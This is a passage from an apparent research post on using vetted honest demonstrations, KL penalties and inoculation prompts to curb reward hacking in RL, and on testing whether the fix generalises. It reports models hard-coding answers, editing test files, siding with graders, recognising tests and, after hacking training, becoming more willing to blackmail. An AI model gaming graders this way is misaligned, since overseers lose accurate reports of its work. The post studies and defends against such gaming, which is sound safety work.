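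The realignment experiments support training on the anchors last, since a misaligned model seemed to recover after 120 examples. But by then RL may have damaged more than the model's honesty. In *Countdown-Code*, some models stopped solving problems correctly as they came to rely on cheating, and 100 demonstrations can't replace that much lost practice. Further RL on the same graders could also bring the hacking back quickly.

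If the anchors are mixed into the main training run, the model keeps learning from them while the graders are rewarding shortcuts. Anchors made up 5% of the data in OpenAI's run on good conduct and half of each batch in FEST. The main risk is that the model memorises such a small set.

A toy model makes the difference clearer. Suppose a model takes a shortcut with probability p and otherwise works honestly, and the shortcut earns Δ more reward on average. Simple policy-gradient RL, which adjusts the model in whatever direction raises its expected reward, then changes p at the rate

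dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δ.

This rate is always positive, so hacking always increases, though slowly while it is rare. Going from 10% to 50% takes about 13/Δ units of training time, and going from 1% to 50% takes about 108/Δ. If training on the anchors first lowers hacking from 10% to 1%, the rise to 50% takes about eight times as long but still happens.

Now suppose every training step also makes the honest demonstrations more likely, with weight λ. The rate becomes

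dp/dt = p²(1 − p)[(1 − p)Δ − λ].

If λ is at least as large as Δ, hacking declines from any starting point. If λ is smaller, the hacking rate settles at 1 − λ/Δ, so when λ is half of Δ, the model hacks half the time. In this toy model, using anchors early delays hacking, while keeping them in the training mix determines the final hacking rate.

The toy model overstates the benefit of mixing because, in it, a single tendency governs behaviour on both the anchors and the other tasks. A real model can memorise the anchors and still hack on other tasks, and once it reproduces the anchors perfectly, training on them no longer counteracts the hacking. Training on the anchors first delays the hacking, but many RL methods rescale rewards in a way that would shorten this delay.

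Continuing to use demonstrations during RL may also explain why bad ones did little harm in *Right in the Right Way*, where they made up a tenth of the set, but led to near-total cheating on the same puzzle in *Countdown-Code*, where they made up 1.2%. *Countdown-Code* used its demonstrations only before RL, while *Right in the Right Way* used them as a source of reward throughout. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

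### The loss functions

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Let A be the anchor set, with n demonstrations, and U the unvetted set, with N examples. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Plain mixing in SFT uses the loss

L = −[ Σ_U log π(y|x) + Σ_A log π(y|x) ] / (N + n).

The first sum covers the unvetted examples, and the second covers the anchors. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the given responses. Every example counts equally, so the anchors have just under 1% of the total weight.

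Up-weighting multiplies the anchor terms by a number w:

L = −[ Σ_U log π(y|x) + w Σ_A log π(y|x) ] / (N + w·n).

The anchors' share is now w·n / (N + w·n). In the running example, a weight of 5.3 gives them 5% of the total, 20 gives them 17%, and 100 gives them half. Showing each demonstration w times has much the same effect. Since log π(y|x) is a sum over the response's tokens, a long demonstration counts for more than a short one unless the developer divides by its length.

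RL has no fixed responses for the unvetted tasks, so the grader's reward r replaces the first sum. With a KL penalty added, the loss is

L = −E[ r(x, y) ] − (λ/n) Σ_A log π(y|x) + (β/n) Σ_A KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The first term is the average reward over the unvetted tasks and the model's own attempts at them, with a minus sign because training lowers the loss. The second rewards the model for finding the vetted responses likely, and λ sets its strength. The third, with strength β, penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref on the anchor prompts. Its size is

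KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reference model works honestly on a task 90% of the time. If training lowers that to 80%, the penalty is about 0.04. If it lowers it to 50%, the penalty is about 0.51. The term therefore tolerates small changes and resists large ones.

The imitation term needs a vetted response and pulls the model towards that exact text, whereas the KL term needs only a prompt and a reference model that behaves well on it, so the developer can also use it on prompts that have no demonstration. The KL term also worked better than plain mixing in the experiment with bad medical advice. But it preserves the reference model's faults too. If the original model already cheats on half the separating cases, the developer should first fine-tune it on the anchors and, if the resulting model behaves better,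 use that as the reference.

### Adding a permissive prompt

Under the October 2025 proposal, the developer also adds a permissive prompt to the unvetted tasks but not to the anchors, and removes it after training. The RL loss uses graded attempts that the model makes with this prompt, and the anchor terms don't change.

Tan and colleagues suggest that permissive prompts work by making bad examples less surprising to the model. In supervised fine-tuning on a choice between two responses, an example pushes the model in proportion to one minus the probability it already gave that response. If a model hard-codes answers 10% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 90% under a permissive one, a hard-coded example pushes it nine times as hard under the ordinary prompt as under the permissive one.

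This would explain why a prompt that names the exact behaviour tends to work better than a general one. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well the prompt then kept the model from learning that behaviour. In four of five cases the two correlated, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model hack before training, so this measure couldn't be used to rank them.

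In a task about restaurant reviews, telling the model which reviews to overrate worked better than a vague instruction. Small wording changes could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in arithmetic, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

A general prompt can still prevent broad misconduct. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three data sets that normally cause emergent misalignment, and most of the misalignment disappeared. However, the models kept the narrow habits in the data, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt. The researchers wanted to block only the wider effect, but the developer wants to block the habit itself, so the prompt has to describe it.

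Realistic hacks are harder to describe. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites earlier work by Jose in which complex behaviour needed a specific prompt. The data contained code that looked reasonable but hid the expected answers in its error handling. Asking the model to reward hack whenever it could did not prevent the wider misalignment, but a long prompt adapted from the one that had generated the data eventually did.

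This is a serious problem for the October 2025 proposal, which relies on a general prompt because the developer doesn't know where the loopholes are. A developer who could describe every loophole in that much detail could often fix the graders instead.

### Data that are only partly bad

The closest test of using two prompts is a toy experiment by Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without any added prompt, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half and left the French half alone, the model reliably answered in French. Inoculating the French half instead had the opposite effect.

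The result supports the basic idea that examples under the ordinary prompt can determine the model's default. But those examples made up half the data, compared with 1% in the proposal, and the researchers knew which examples to put under which prompt.

The developer would put the permissive prompt on all 10,000 tasks, including those the model solves honestly. The two inoculation papers seem to disagree about whether this works. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of hacked and correct solutions and put a request to hack before each one. With every such prompt they tried, the model wrote more correct code than it had before training. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code, and included a trigger in the user's message only in the insecure examples. Calling the assistant evil in every prompt did little to stop the trigger from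 causing misconduct, but a prompt that described the assistant as evil only when an unusual token appeared worked well.

The experiments may be less contradictory than they look. In the insecure-code data, the trigger predicted bad behaviour perfectly and the general prompt didn't predict it at all, so training favoured learning the trigger. No such marker separated the hacked solutions from the correct ones. In the running example, the task family could act as a marker. If only the medical-summary grader is faulty, then "this is a medical summary" predicts cheating better than a permissive prompt that appears on every task. A safer prompt would say that the model may use a shortcut where the grader accepts one, since this is true of every task, but such general wording tends to work less well.

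Training a model on honest examples with prompts that ask it to cheat might also teach it to ignore instructions. Wichers and colleagues tested this by adding their prompts to entirely clean data, then measuring how well the models followed instructions in general. The prompts made no difference for a model trained on code, but a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Task performance did not fall significantly in any of their settings, so a developer who tracked only task scores would have missed the harm.

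In preliminary experiments on Reddit replies and coding, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training. The researchers suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in data that preserves its ability to follow instructions.

### Permissive prompts in reinforcement learning

Both inoculation papers used SFT, but *Countdown-Code* has since tried the method with RL. It told the contaminated Qwen model to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction afterwards. The model cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. However, its rate of honest solutions dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests was worse. A mild version of that instruction left honest solutions at around 40%, and a stricter one reduced them to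 zero.

If a model cheats whenever it can during training, it gets little practice at doing tasks honestly. One way around this is to have the model attempt each task under the ordinary prompt, then use the permissive prompt when updating the weights. Wichers and colleagues proposed this for future work and noted that Azarbal and colleagues were already experimenting with different prompts for the two steps. The model would then cheat less during training, but the update would use a different prompt from the one that produced the attempt.

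Jose and Stastny tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. It learned to hack in nearly every attempt and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. When the training prompt called hacking "aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to hack but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never hacked. Putting the same message in documents before RL did not help. They also mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

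That experiment measured whether hacking spread into other misconduct, so it supports using permissive prompts to protect against a broader change of character. However, the evidence that these prompts stop the model from hacking under an ordinary prompt in RL comes mainly from *Countdown-Code*, a puzzle with a known loophole.

### Learning to respond to the prompt

Perhaps the permissive prompt works only because it is recognisable text. The model may learn to behave one way when the text is present and another when it is absent, whatever the text means. In that case, useful skills could also become tied to the prompt.

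Both inoculation papers tested unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, and these worked much worse than relevant ones, so the meaning of the prompt clearly matters. But later experiments suggest that part of the effect comes simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. In some of them, using two different harmless system prompts was enough to lower emergent misalignment. Inoculation often weakened the wanted behaviour too. Rewording the prompt thousands of ways helped the model show the wanted behaviour under ordinary prompts, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour.

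Anchors under the ordinary prompt help with this because they show the model what to do when the permissive text is missing. But they can't cover everything the model learned from 10,000 other tasks, so its skills may still be weaker under the ordinary prompt.

Users also write requests that fall between the two prompts. "Just get the tests passing" sounds permissive, though most people who write it want working code. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt that had never appeared in training, "You write insecure code", could still set off broad misconduct in an inoculated model. Some anchors should therefore use requests that sound permissive but are meant to get honest work.

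### Describing the grader instead

In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the grader, and the deployment prompt names a better grader. This keeps a link between the graded tasks and ordinary use.

In their experiment on sums, Harris and colleagues gave the model a user's answer and asked whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. If it was right, the model received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. A label described how suggestible the evaluator was, which set s. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the deployment label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed.

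With the label, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without it. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the labels during training removed the benefit, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. These averages include the three of nine runs in which the model never learned to follow the label.

Honesty received a higher reward than agreement whenever s was below 1, which was half the range used in training, so the deployment label extended a pattern the model had already seen. The label worked less well in the experiment on political answers, where every training response was slanted. Two such different experiments aren't conclusive, but they suggest that labels work better when training includes some examples of good judgement.

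An anchor set could supply those examples. The developer might label the ordinary tasks "an automatic test checks one input" and the anchors "two experts read every action". Nobody appears to have tried this, and it could teach the model to behave well only when it believes that experts are watching. The expert label would also be false in deployment, where usually nobody checks the model's work, and a capable model might realise that. A label such as "judge this by what the person needs" avoids the false claim but is less specific about the grader.

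### How continued reinforcement learning can undo the work

Good conduct learned from the anchor set may fade if RL continues with faulty graders. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

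In the running example, a trick for editing test files helps only in the coding families, so training strengthens it only there. The habit of working out what the grader rewards and providing it helps in all 20 families, so success in any of them can strengthen it. Training on varied tasks is normally a good way to teach general skills, but here it could also teach a general form of the wrong reading.

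*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler mathematical model, similarly found that enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant, even when it started out very rare. When initial rarity and training variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating was roughly a straight line, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. If real training works this way, using the anchors first would raise the amount of variety needed for reward-seeking to dominate, but enough variety would still produce that outcome.

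Not every model seems to follow this pattern. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment in which later versions of o3 adapted more to what they believed graders wanted, this time using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Since neither outcome is certain, the developer should measure erosion on their own model.

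Doing what was asked is also a general strategy, and it earns full reward wherever the grader is sound. But reward-seeking earns just as much there, and more where the grader is faulty. To reverse that advantage, the developer needs some tasks on which reward-seeking earns less reward than doing what was asked.

*Countdown-Code* tested a penalty for detected cheating. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failed attempt earned 0, and a detected cheat earned 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.75, cheating still earned 0.25, so an honest attempt had a higher expected reward only if its chance of success was above 25%. With a penalty of 0.25, that chance had to be above 75%. As expected, larger penalties worked better. They also reduced hacking on two sets of ordinary coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. The model kept improving at honest solutions.

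Applying the penalty only required checking whether the files had changed, because every cheat in that puzzle changed them. The developer can add similar checks to many coding tasks. Medical summaries have no equally simple test, so the developer has to rely more on the anchors there.

### Warning signs during training

The developer can catch most of these failures by tracking the reward along with the model's behavior on separating cases kept out of the training data. Each case needs a known shortcut and a reliable way to tell whether the model took it, but no demonstration.

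| Failure | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorises the anchors | It reproduces them almost perfectly but cheats on new cases from the same families | Fewer repeats, more varied cases, a stronger KL penalty |
| The anchors have too little weight | Cheating on the separate cases rises along with the reward | A larger λ, or a fix for the worst grader |
| The anchors have too much weight | Progress on sound graders stalls, or the model complains about good tests | A smaller λ |
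| RL erodes an early improvement | Cheating was low after fine-tuning but rises between saved versions | Anchors in every batch, and an earlier version of the model |
| The permissive prompt is too vague | Before training, the model cheats no more with it than without it | Specific wording for each family, or no permissive prompt |
| The model learns to ignore instructions | Scores on a general instruction-following test fall | A prompt that fits honest work too, and more ordinary instruction data |
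| Skills become tied to the permissive prompt | Honest accuracy is much lower under the ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompts on some tasks with sound graders |
| Cheating leaks into ordinary use | The model cheats when a user mentions tests or scores | Anchors that use similar wording |

The reward can rise even when any of these failures occurs. The developer should also read a sample of high-scoring attempts from each family, because the separate cases cover only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

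### A default recipe

The evidence favours using the anchors both before and during RL. For the running example, a reasonable first attempt would be:

1. Fix any grader with a known loophole, and penalise file tampering wherever a simple check can detect it.
2. Fine-tune the model on the 100 demonstrations for two or three passes, along with ordinary instruction-following data. Stop early if cheating on the separate cases stops falling.
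3. Save this model as the reference for the KL penalty.
4. Run RL on the 10,000 tasks under the ordinary prompt, with anchors making up about 5% of each batch. In a batch of 256, that is 13 demonstrations, and each one appears about five times for every pass through the tasks.
5. Test the separate cases about every 50 steps. If cheating rises in two tests in a row, go back to the last good version and increase λ or β.
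6. Compare this with a short trial that uses permissive prompts in the families whose loopholes the developer can describe. Adopt them only if cheating falls under the ordinary prompt and honest accuracy holds up.

The 5% share comes from OpenAI's run, which didn't use fixed demonstrations, so it is only a starting point. The right values of λ and β depend on the model, the graders and the scale of the rewards. A small trial should use at least three random seeds for each setting, because a third of the runs on sums failed under identical conditions.

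Leaving out the permissive prompt at first is a judgement call. The prompt did very well on one puzzle, and it might do better than the recipe if the developer's model responds strongly to it. But it adds several ways to fail, and the general version, which would cover unknown loopholes, has the weakest evidence behind it.

If a model still cheats a little after RL, the developer can train it once more on the anchors, which takes little compute. If the model was cheating heavily before this final pass, a good result afterwards may mean only that the cheating is harder to detect. The developer should then return to an earlier version of the model and fix the grader that rewarded the cheating.

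## Testing whether the intended reading reached untrained tasks

A model that stops cheating on bug fixes after training on vetted bug fixes may have learned only to fix bugs honestly. To find out whether it also stopped cheating on other kinds of tasks, the developer has to test it on task families that the vetted demonstrations didn't cover.

### Leaving families out in turn

Suppose the 100 demonstrations cover all 20 families, five in each. The developer trains five versions of the model, each without the demonstrations from a different four families, so that every family's demonstrations are left out once. Each version trains on the other 80 demonstrations and on all 10,000 tasks. Tasks in the four families keep their faulty graders, because the test is whether demonstrations from other families can stop the model from learning the shortcuts those graders reward.

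Testing a single group of four could mislead the developer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models to obey simple constraints on their answers, leaving out one category at a time. Leaving out the constraints on length or keywords made the model noticeably worse on a test that included them, while leaving out those on capital letters or format made almost no difference. Closely related tasks, such as bug fixing and code review, should be left out together, since demonstrations of one could easily help with the other.

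The developer also needs four comparisons:

| Compared with | If the anchor set does no better |
|---|---|
| No anchors | The demonstrations had no effect |
| As many unvetted, high-scoring examples from the same families | The vetting made no difference |
| Unvetted examples as long as the vetted ones | Length may explain the benefit |
| As many vetted examples, all from one family | Variety made no difference |

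The third comparison is there because length distorted one of the realignment experiments. The fourth needs 75 more demonstrations from one family, which would cost $30,000. Comparing 20 demonstrations from one family with 20 from many would need only 15 more and cost $6,000.

With three random seeds for each version, the full design takes 51 training runs. Each of the three sets that change as families rotate needs 15 runs, and each of the other two needs three. If a short trial used 1% of the $24 million in computation estimated earlier for the full run, 51 trials would cost about $12 million. The developer can save almost half of that by testing the two unvetted sets on only one group of four families, and more by using a smaller model.

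Three seeds are too few to rule out frequent failures. If a third of the developer's runs would fail, as in the experiment on users' sums, three runs in a row would still all succeed about 30% of the time. The developer would need eight successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The rotation tests the training recipe, not the model the developer will release. The released model trains on all 100 demonstrations, so none of the 20 task families is new to it. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks requires one or two families from outside the 20.

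### What to count

The test should count only cases where the readings lead to different behaviour. If one task in ten offers a shortcut and the model takes it 30% of the time, the cheating rate across a random sample of tasks will be only 3%.

The altered coding tests that Zhong and colleagues built are convenient because a model can pass them only by cheating. Other task families need a separate check for each shortcut. As in vetting, the developer should first confirm that the model can find the shortcut when the prompt permits it.

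### How many trials

If a model cheats with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 50 trials, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 6%. With no failures in 300 trials, it could be as high as about 1%. A single failure raises those limits to about 9% and 1.6%.

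With 20 families, the developer needs 1,000 trials to run 50 in each, or 6,000 to run 300 in each. Those totals give 95% confidence in each family's limit separately. To be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold at once, the developer needs 97 clean trials per family for the 6% limit (1,940 in total), or 597 per family for the 1% limit (11,940 in total).

Reporting an average of at most 1% from 300 trials spread over the 20 families could miss a family with a much higher cheating rate. Each family gets only 15 trials, and one with a 10% cheating rate would show no failures in 15 trials about one time in five.

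Comparing two versions of the model takes fewer trials when the difference is large. At the usual 5% significance level, about 55 trials of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25%. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes about 350 of each.

Writing the cases will probably cost more than running them. If each case takes an hour to write at $100 an hour, 1,000 cases cost $100,000, two and a half times as much as the anchor set. The developer can reuse the cases for every version and seed, as long as none are used in training. However, each seed produces a different model, so 50 trials on each of three seeds are not equivalent to 150 trials of one model.

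### Instruction-following benchmarks

Public benchmarks are much cheaper, but they mostly don't measure whether the intended reading reached untrained tasks. IFEval has 541 prompts but only 25 types of constraint, each of which a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. Developers have trained heavily on these types.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether skill at following one set of constraints carries over to new ones. Its 300 prompts use 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. Training on a wider range of constraints raised the scores to 92.2% and 45.9%.

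Scores have since risen. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. In May, Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 75.9% for GPT-5.5, and 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models.

A high score doesn't show that the model did what the person wanted. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained tended to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *LIFT* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of constraints. Its IFBench score rose by 16 points, while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Some answers contained little more than the required words, which is reward hacking that shows up on IFBench as improvement.

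In Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark, the tested model writes a document, and a language model judge also checks whether each section has the required content. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 when the constraints applied to particular sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. This benchmark comes closer to measuring whether the model did the task, but the judge's agreement with people was only moderate (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

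### Tests against a model spec

A model spec covers far more of what a developer intends. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of OpenAI's spec. In one, the developer limits the model to one haiku per response and the user asks for three, so the model should write only one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a seven-point scale, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

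The haiku prompt is a good test case because pleasing the user and following the instructions lead to different answers. But there are fewer than three prompts per clause, far too few to put a useful limit on how often any one kind of failure occurs. Guo and Wolfe also say that the prompts are everyday, text-only requests and exclude agent tasks, where much of the developer's cheating would occur. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out a similar gap in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, which covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

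An older comparison, *SpecEval* (2025), had each company's models judge themselves against that company's spec. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The ranking is weak evidence of which model behaves best, because the specs differ and a model may miss its own mistakes when it acts as the judge.

### Tests of reward hacking

Tests that offer a shortcut come closer to what the developer needs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. It also gives the lowest and highest cheating rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report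 in Ukrainian, adds the rates for the Claude models and Grok.

| Developer | IFBench, 2026 (higher is better) | Gray Swan cheating rate, December 2026 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 83.3% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 77.1% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 75.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5: 54.3% to 58.6% | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% |

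The two columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the company with the best IFBench score has one of the worst cheating rates, and Anthropic's models are weak on IFBench but rarely cheat. A developer who tested an anchor set with IFBench could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Even the 0.8% average doesn't show whether cheating was spread across scenarios or concentrated in a few. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. Gray Swan also repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which provides less information than testing five different cases.

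The tests also cover few kinds of cheating. *BAITBENCH* uses three families of shortcut, all in artificial machine-learning tasks with tabular data. Its agents often submitted exploits even after recognising them as invalid.

Monitors can also miss cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for this reason. If a monitor catches 70% of cheats and finds none in 300 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, compared with 1% if it caught every cheat.

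### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Like the separating cases, all these tests have the weakness that a model will be honest if it correctly expects honesty to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about their graders. Its method comes closest to directly measuring which reading a model has learned.

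The simplest approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. A late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number but answered 4, following a stray line about a grader that rewarded even numbers. But GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers therefore taught the model what each party preferred by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos and papers. These documents described only the preferences, not how any AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

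Teaching one belief was not enough either. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts to use them, it may have assumed that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final method sets two parties against each other:

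1. Choose a harmless feature of code with two options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Write documents in which the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and a matching set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses double marks.

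The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − rate(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers mostly compared log-odds, defined as log(R / (1 − R)) for a rate R. In the earlier example of o3 and broken promises, the late version's gap was 78 percentage points (87% against 9%), or 4.2 in log-odds. The early version's gap was 16 points, or about 0.7 in log-odds.

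For the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four versions of o3 from successive points in one RL run without safety training. They paired four parties in every combination: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Covering every pairing for each of three features of code required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

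On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so the shift toward the grader was not just a greater sensitivity to the documents' contents in general. The shift was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern as the promise task.

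The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time, but on the other three sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to reward hack by editing test files. For one feature of code, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the hacking models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

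An ordinary test records only what a model does, which may fit several readings. This test keeps the tasks the same but changes the belief about the grader, so a model that does what the user asked should respond to the user's preference in both copies.

The developer could measure the gap on tasks from the left-out families in two models, one trained with anchors and one without. A clearly smaller gap in the model trained with anchors would be good evidence that the intended reading had reached those tasks. This takes four fine-tuned copies for each feature of code. The method could also test for the reading "please whoever chose these demonstrations" if the documents described the reviewers as preferring one style and users the other. Nobody appears to have tried either experiment.

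A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents many times, and models that could recall the new beliefs when asked didn't always use them in their work. The developer should therefore run the same documents on a model known to hack. If that model shows no gap either, the documents didn't work and the result is uninformative. The evidence on o3 is also limited, since it comes from a single RL run and mostly short tasks.

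### Successes that can mislead

A good score may reflect how closely the test resembles the vetted demonstrations. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on tasks like those in their own benchmark. Its score rose by 39.9 points on that benchmark but by only 0.9 on AdvancedIF, for which experts wrote the instructions and criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem after training that resembled the blackmail test.

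It is not always easy to judge beforehand how closely an untrained task resembles the trained ones. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), Ren, He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow several constraints at once. The model gained 7.4 points on IFEval and 6.1 on AgentIF, which uses agent tasks, but only 0.2 on Collie, another unfamiliar test of constraints. The developer should report each left-out family separately, because an average would hide such variation.

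The model may also recognise the test. Searching its reasoning for remarks about graders helps but isn't enough. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts but mentioned it in only 30% to 32%. A better check is to compare how often the model cheats on real tasks whose loopholes were discovered only later and on tasks where the developer planted a loophole. If it cheats much less on the planted ones, it has probably recognised them as tests. Checking samples of the model's work after release can catch cheating that both sets of tasks miss.

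Finally, a model can have a low cheating rate because it follows instructions badly. It might ignore a prompt that permits shortcuts, refuse difficult tasks or give up early. The test should therefore include users who do want a hard-coded value, along with ordinary tasks that have sound graders. A clear fall in the IFBench score after anchor training is also a warning that instruction following has been damaged, though a rise proves little.

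### Accepting the set, enlarging it or vetting every family

The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. A limit of 6% might be acceptable if people review all the model's work, but an agent that works unsupervised needs 1% or lower.

Requiring a perfect record in every family would reject good models, because even a true cheating rate of 0.5% everywhere would produce about five failures in 1,000 trials. For the 6% limit, a workable rule is to pass a family after 50 clean trials, and otherwise to run 100 new cases and allow at most one failure. A family with a true rate of 6% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% about 90% of the time. Of 20 families with a 1% rate, about two would still fail by chance, but five more demonstrations for each would cost only $2,000.

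The comparison with no anchors shows how much of the benefit carries over to the left-out families. Suppose the model cheats in 40% of cases without anchors. With them, it cheats in 4% of cases in covered families and 22% in left-out ones. The anchors cut cheating by 36 points in covered families and 18 points in left-out ones, so half the benefit carries over.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Left-out families pass, the vetted set beats both unvetted sets, and ordinary performance holds up | Accept the set |
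| Left-out families improve but some don't pass | Enlarge the set, starting with the families that failed and their close relatives, then repeat the test with new cases |
| Covered families pass, but left-out families do no better than with no anchors | Vet enough demonstrations for every family |
| Covered families fail too | Fix the graders or the training method first |

Before accepting a set, the developer should also check that the gap in the grader's favour did not grow during RL. If it grew while the cheating rate fell, the model may have learned what the tests reward.

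If doubling the number of demonstrations barely improves results on the left-out families, the developer should stop relying on transfer. Covering all 20 families directly, with 30 demonstrations each, would cost $240,000 at the earlier prices, and any family added later would need its own demonstrations before the model trained on it. Users will also bring tasks that fit none of the 20 families. The developer would have no reason to expect the demonstrations to help with those tasks, and should have people check the model's work on them or keep the model from doing them unsupervised.
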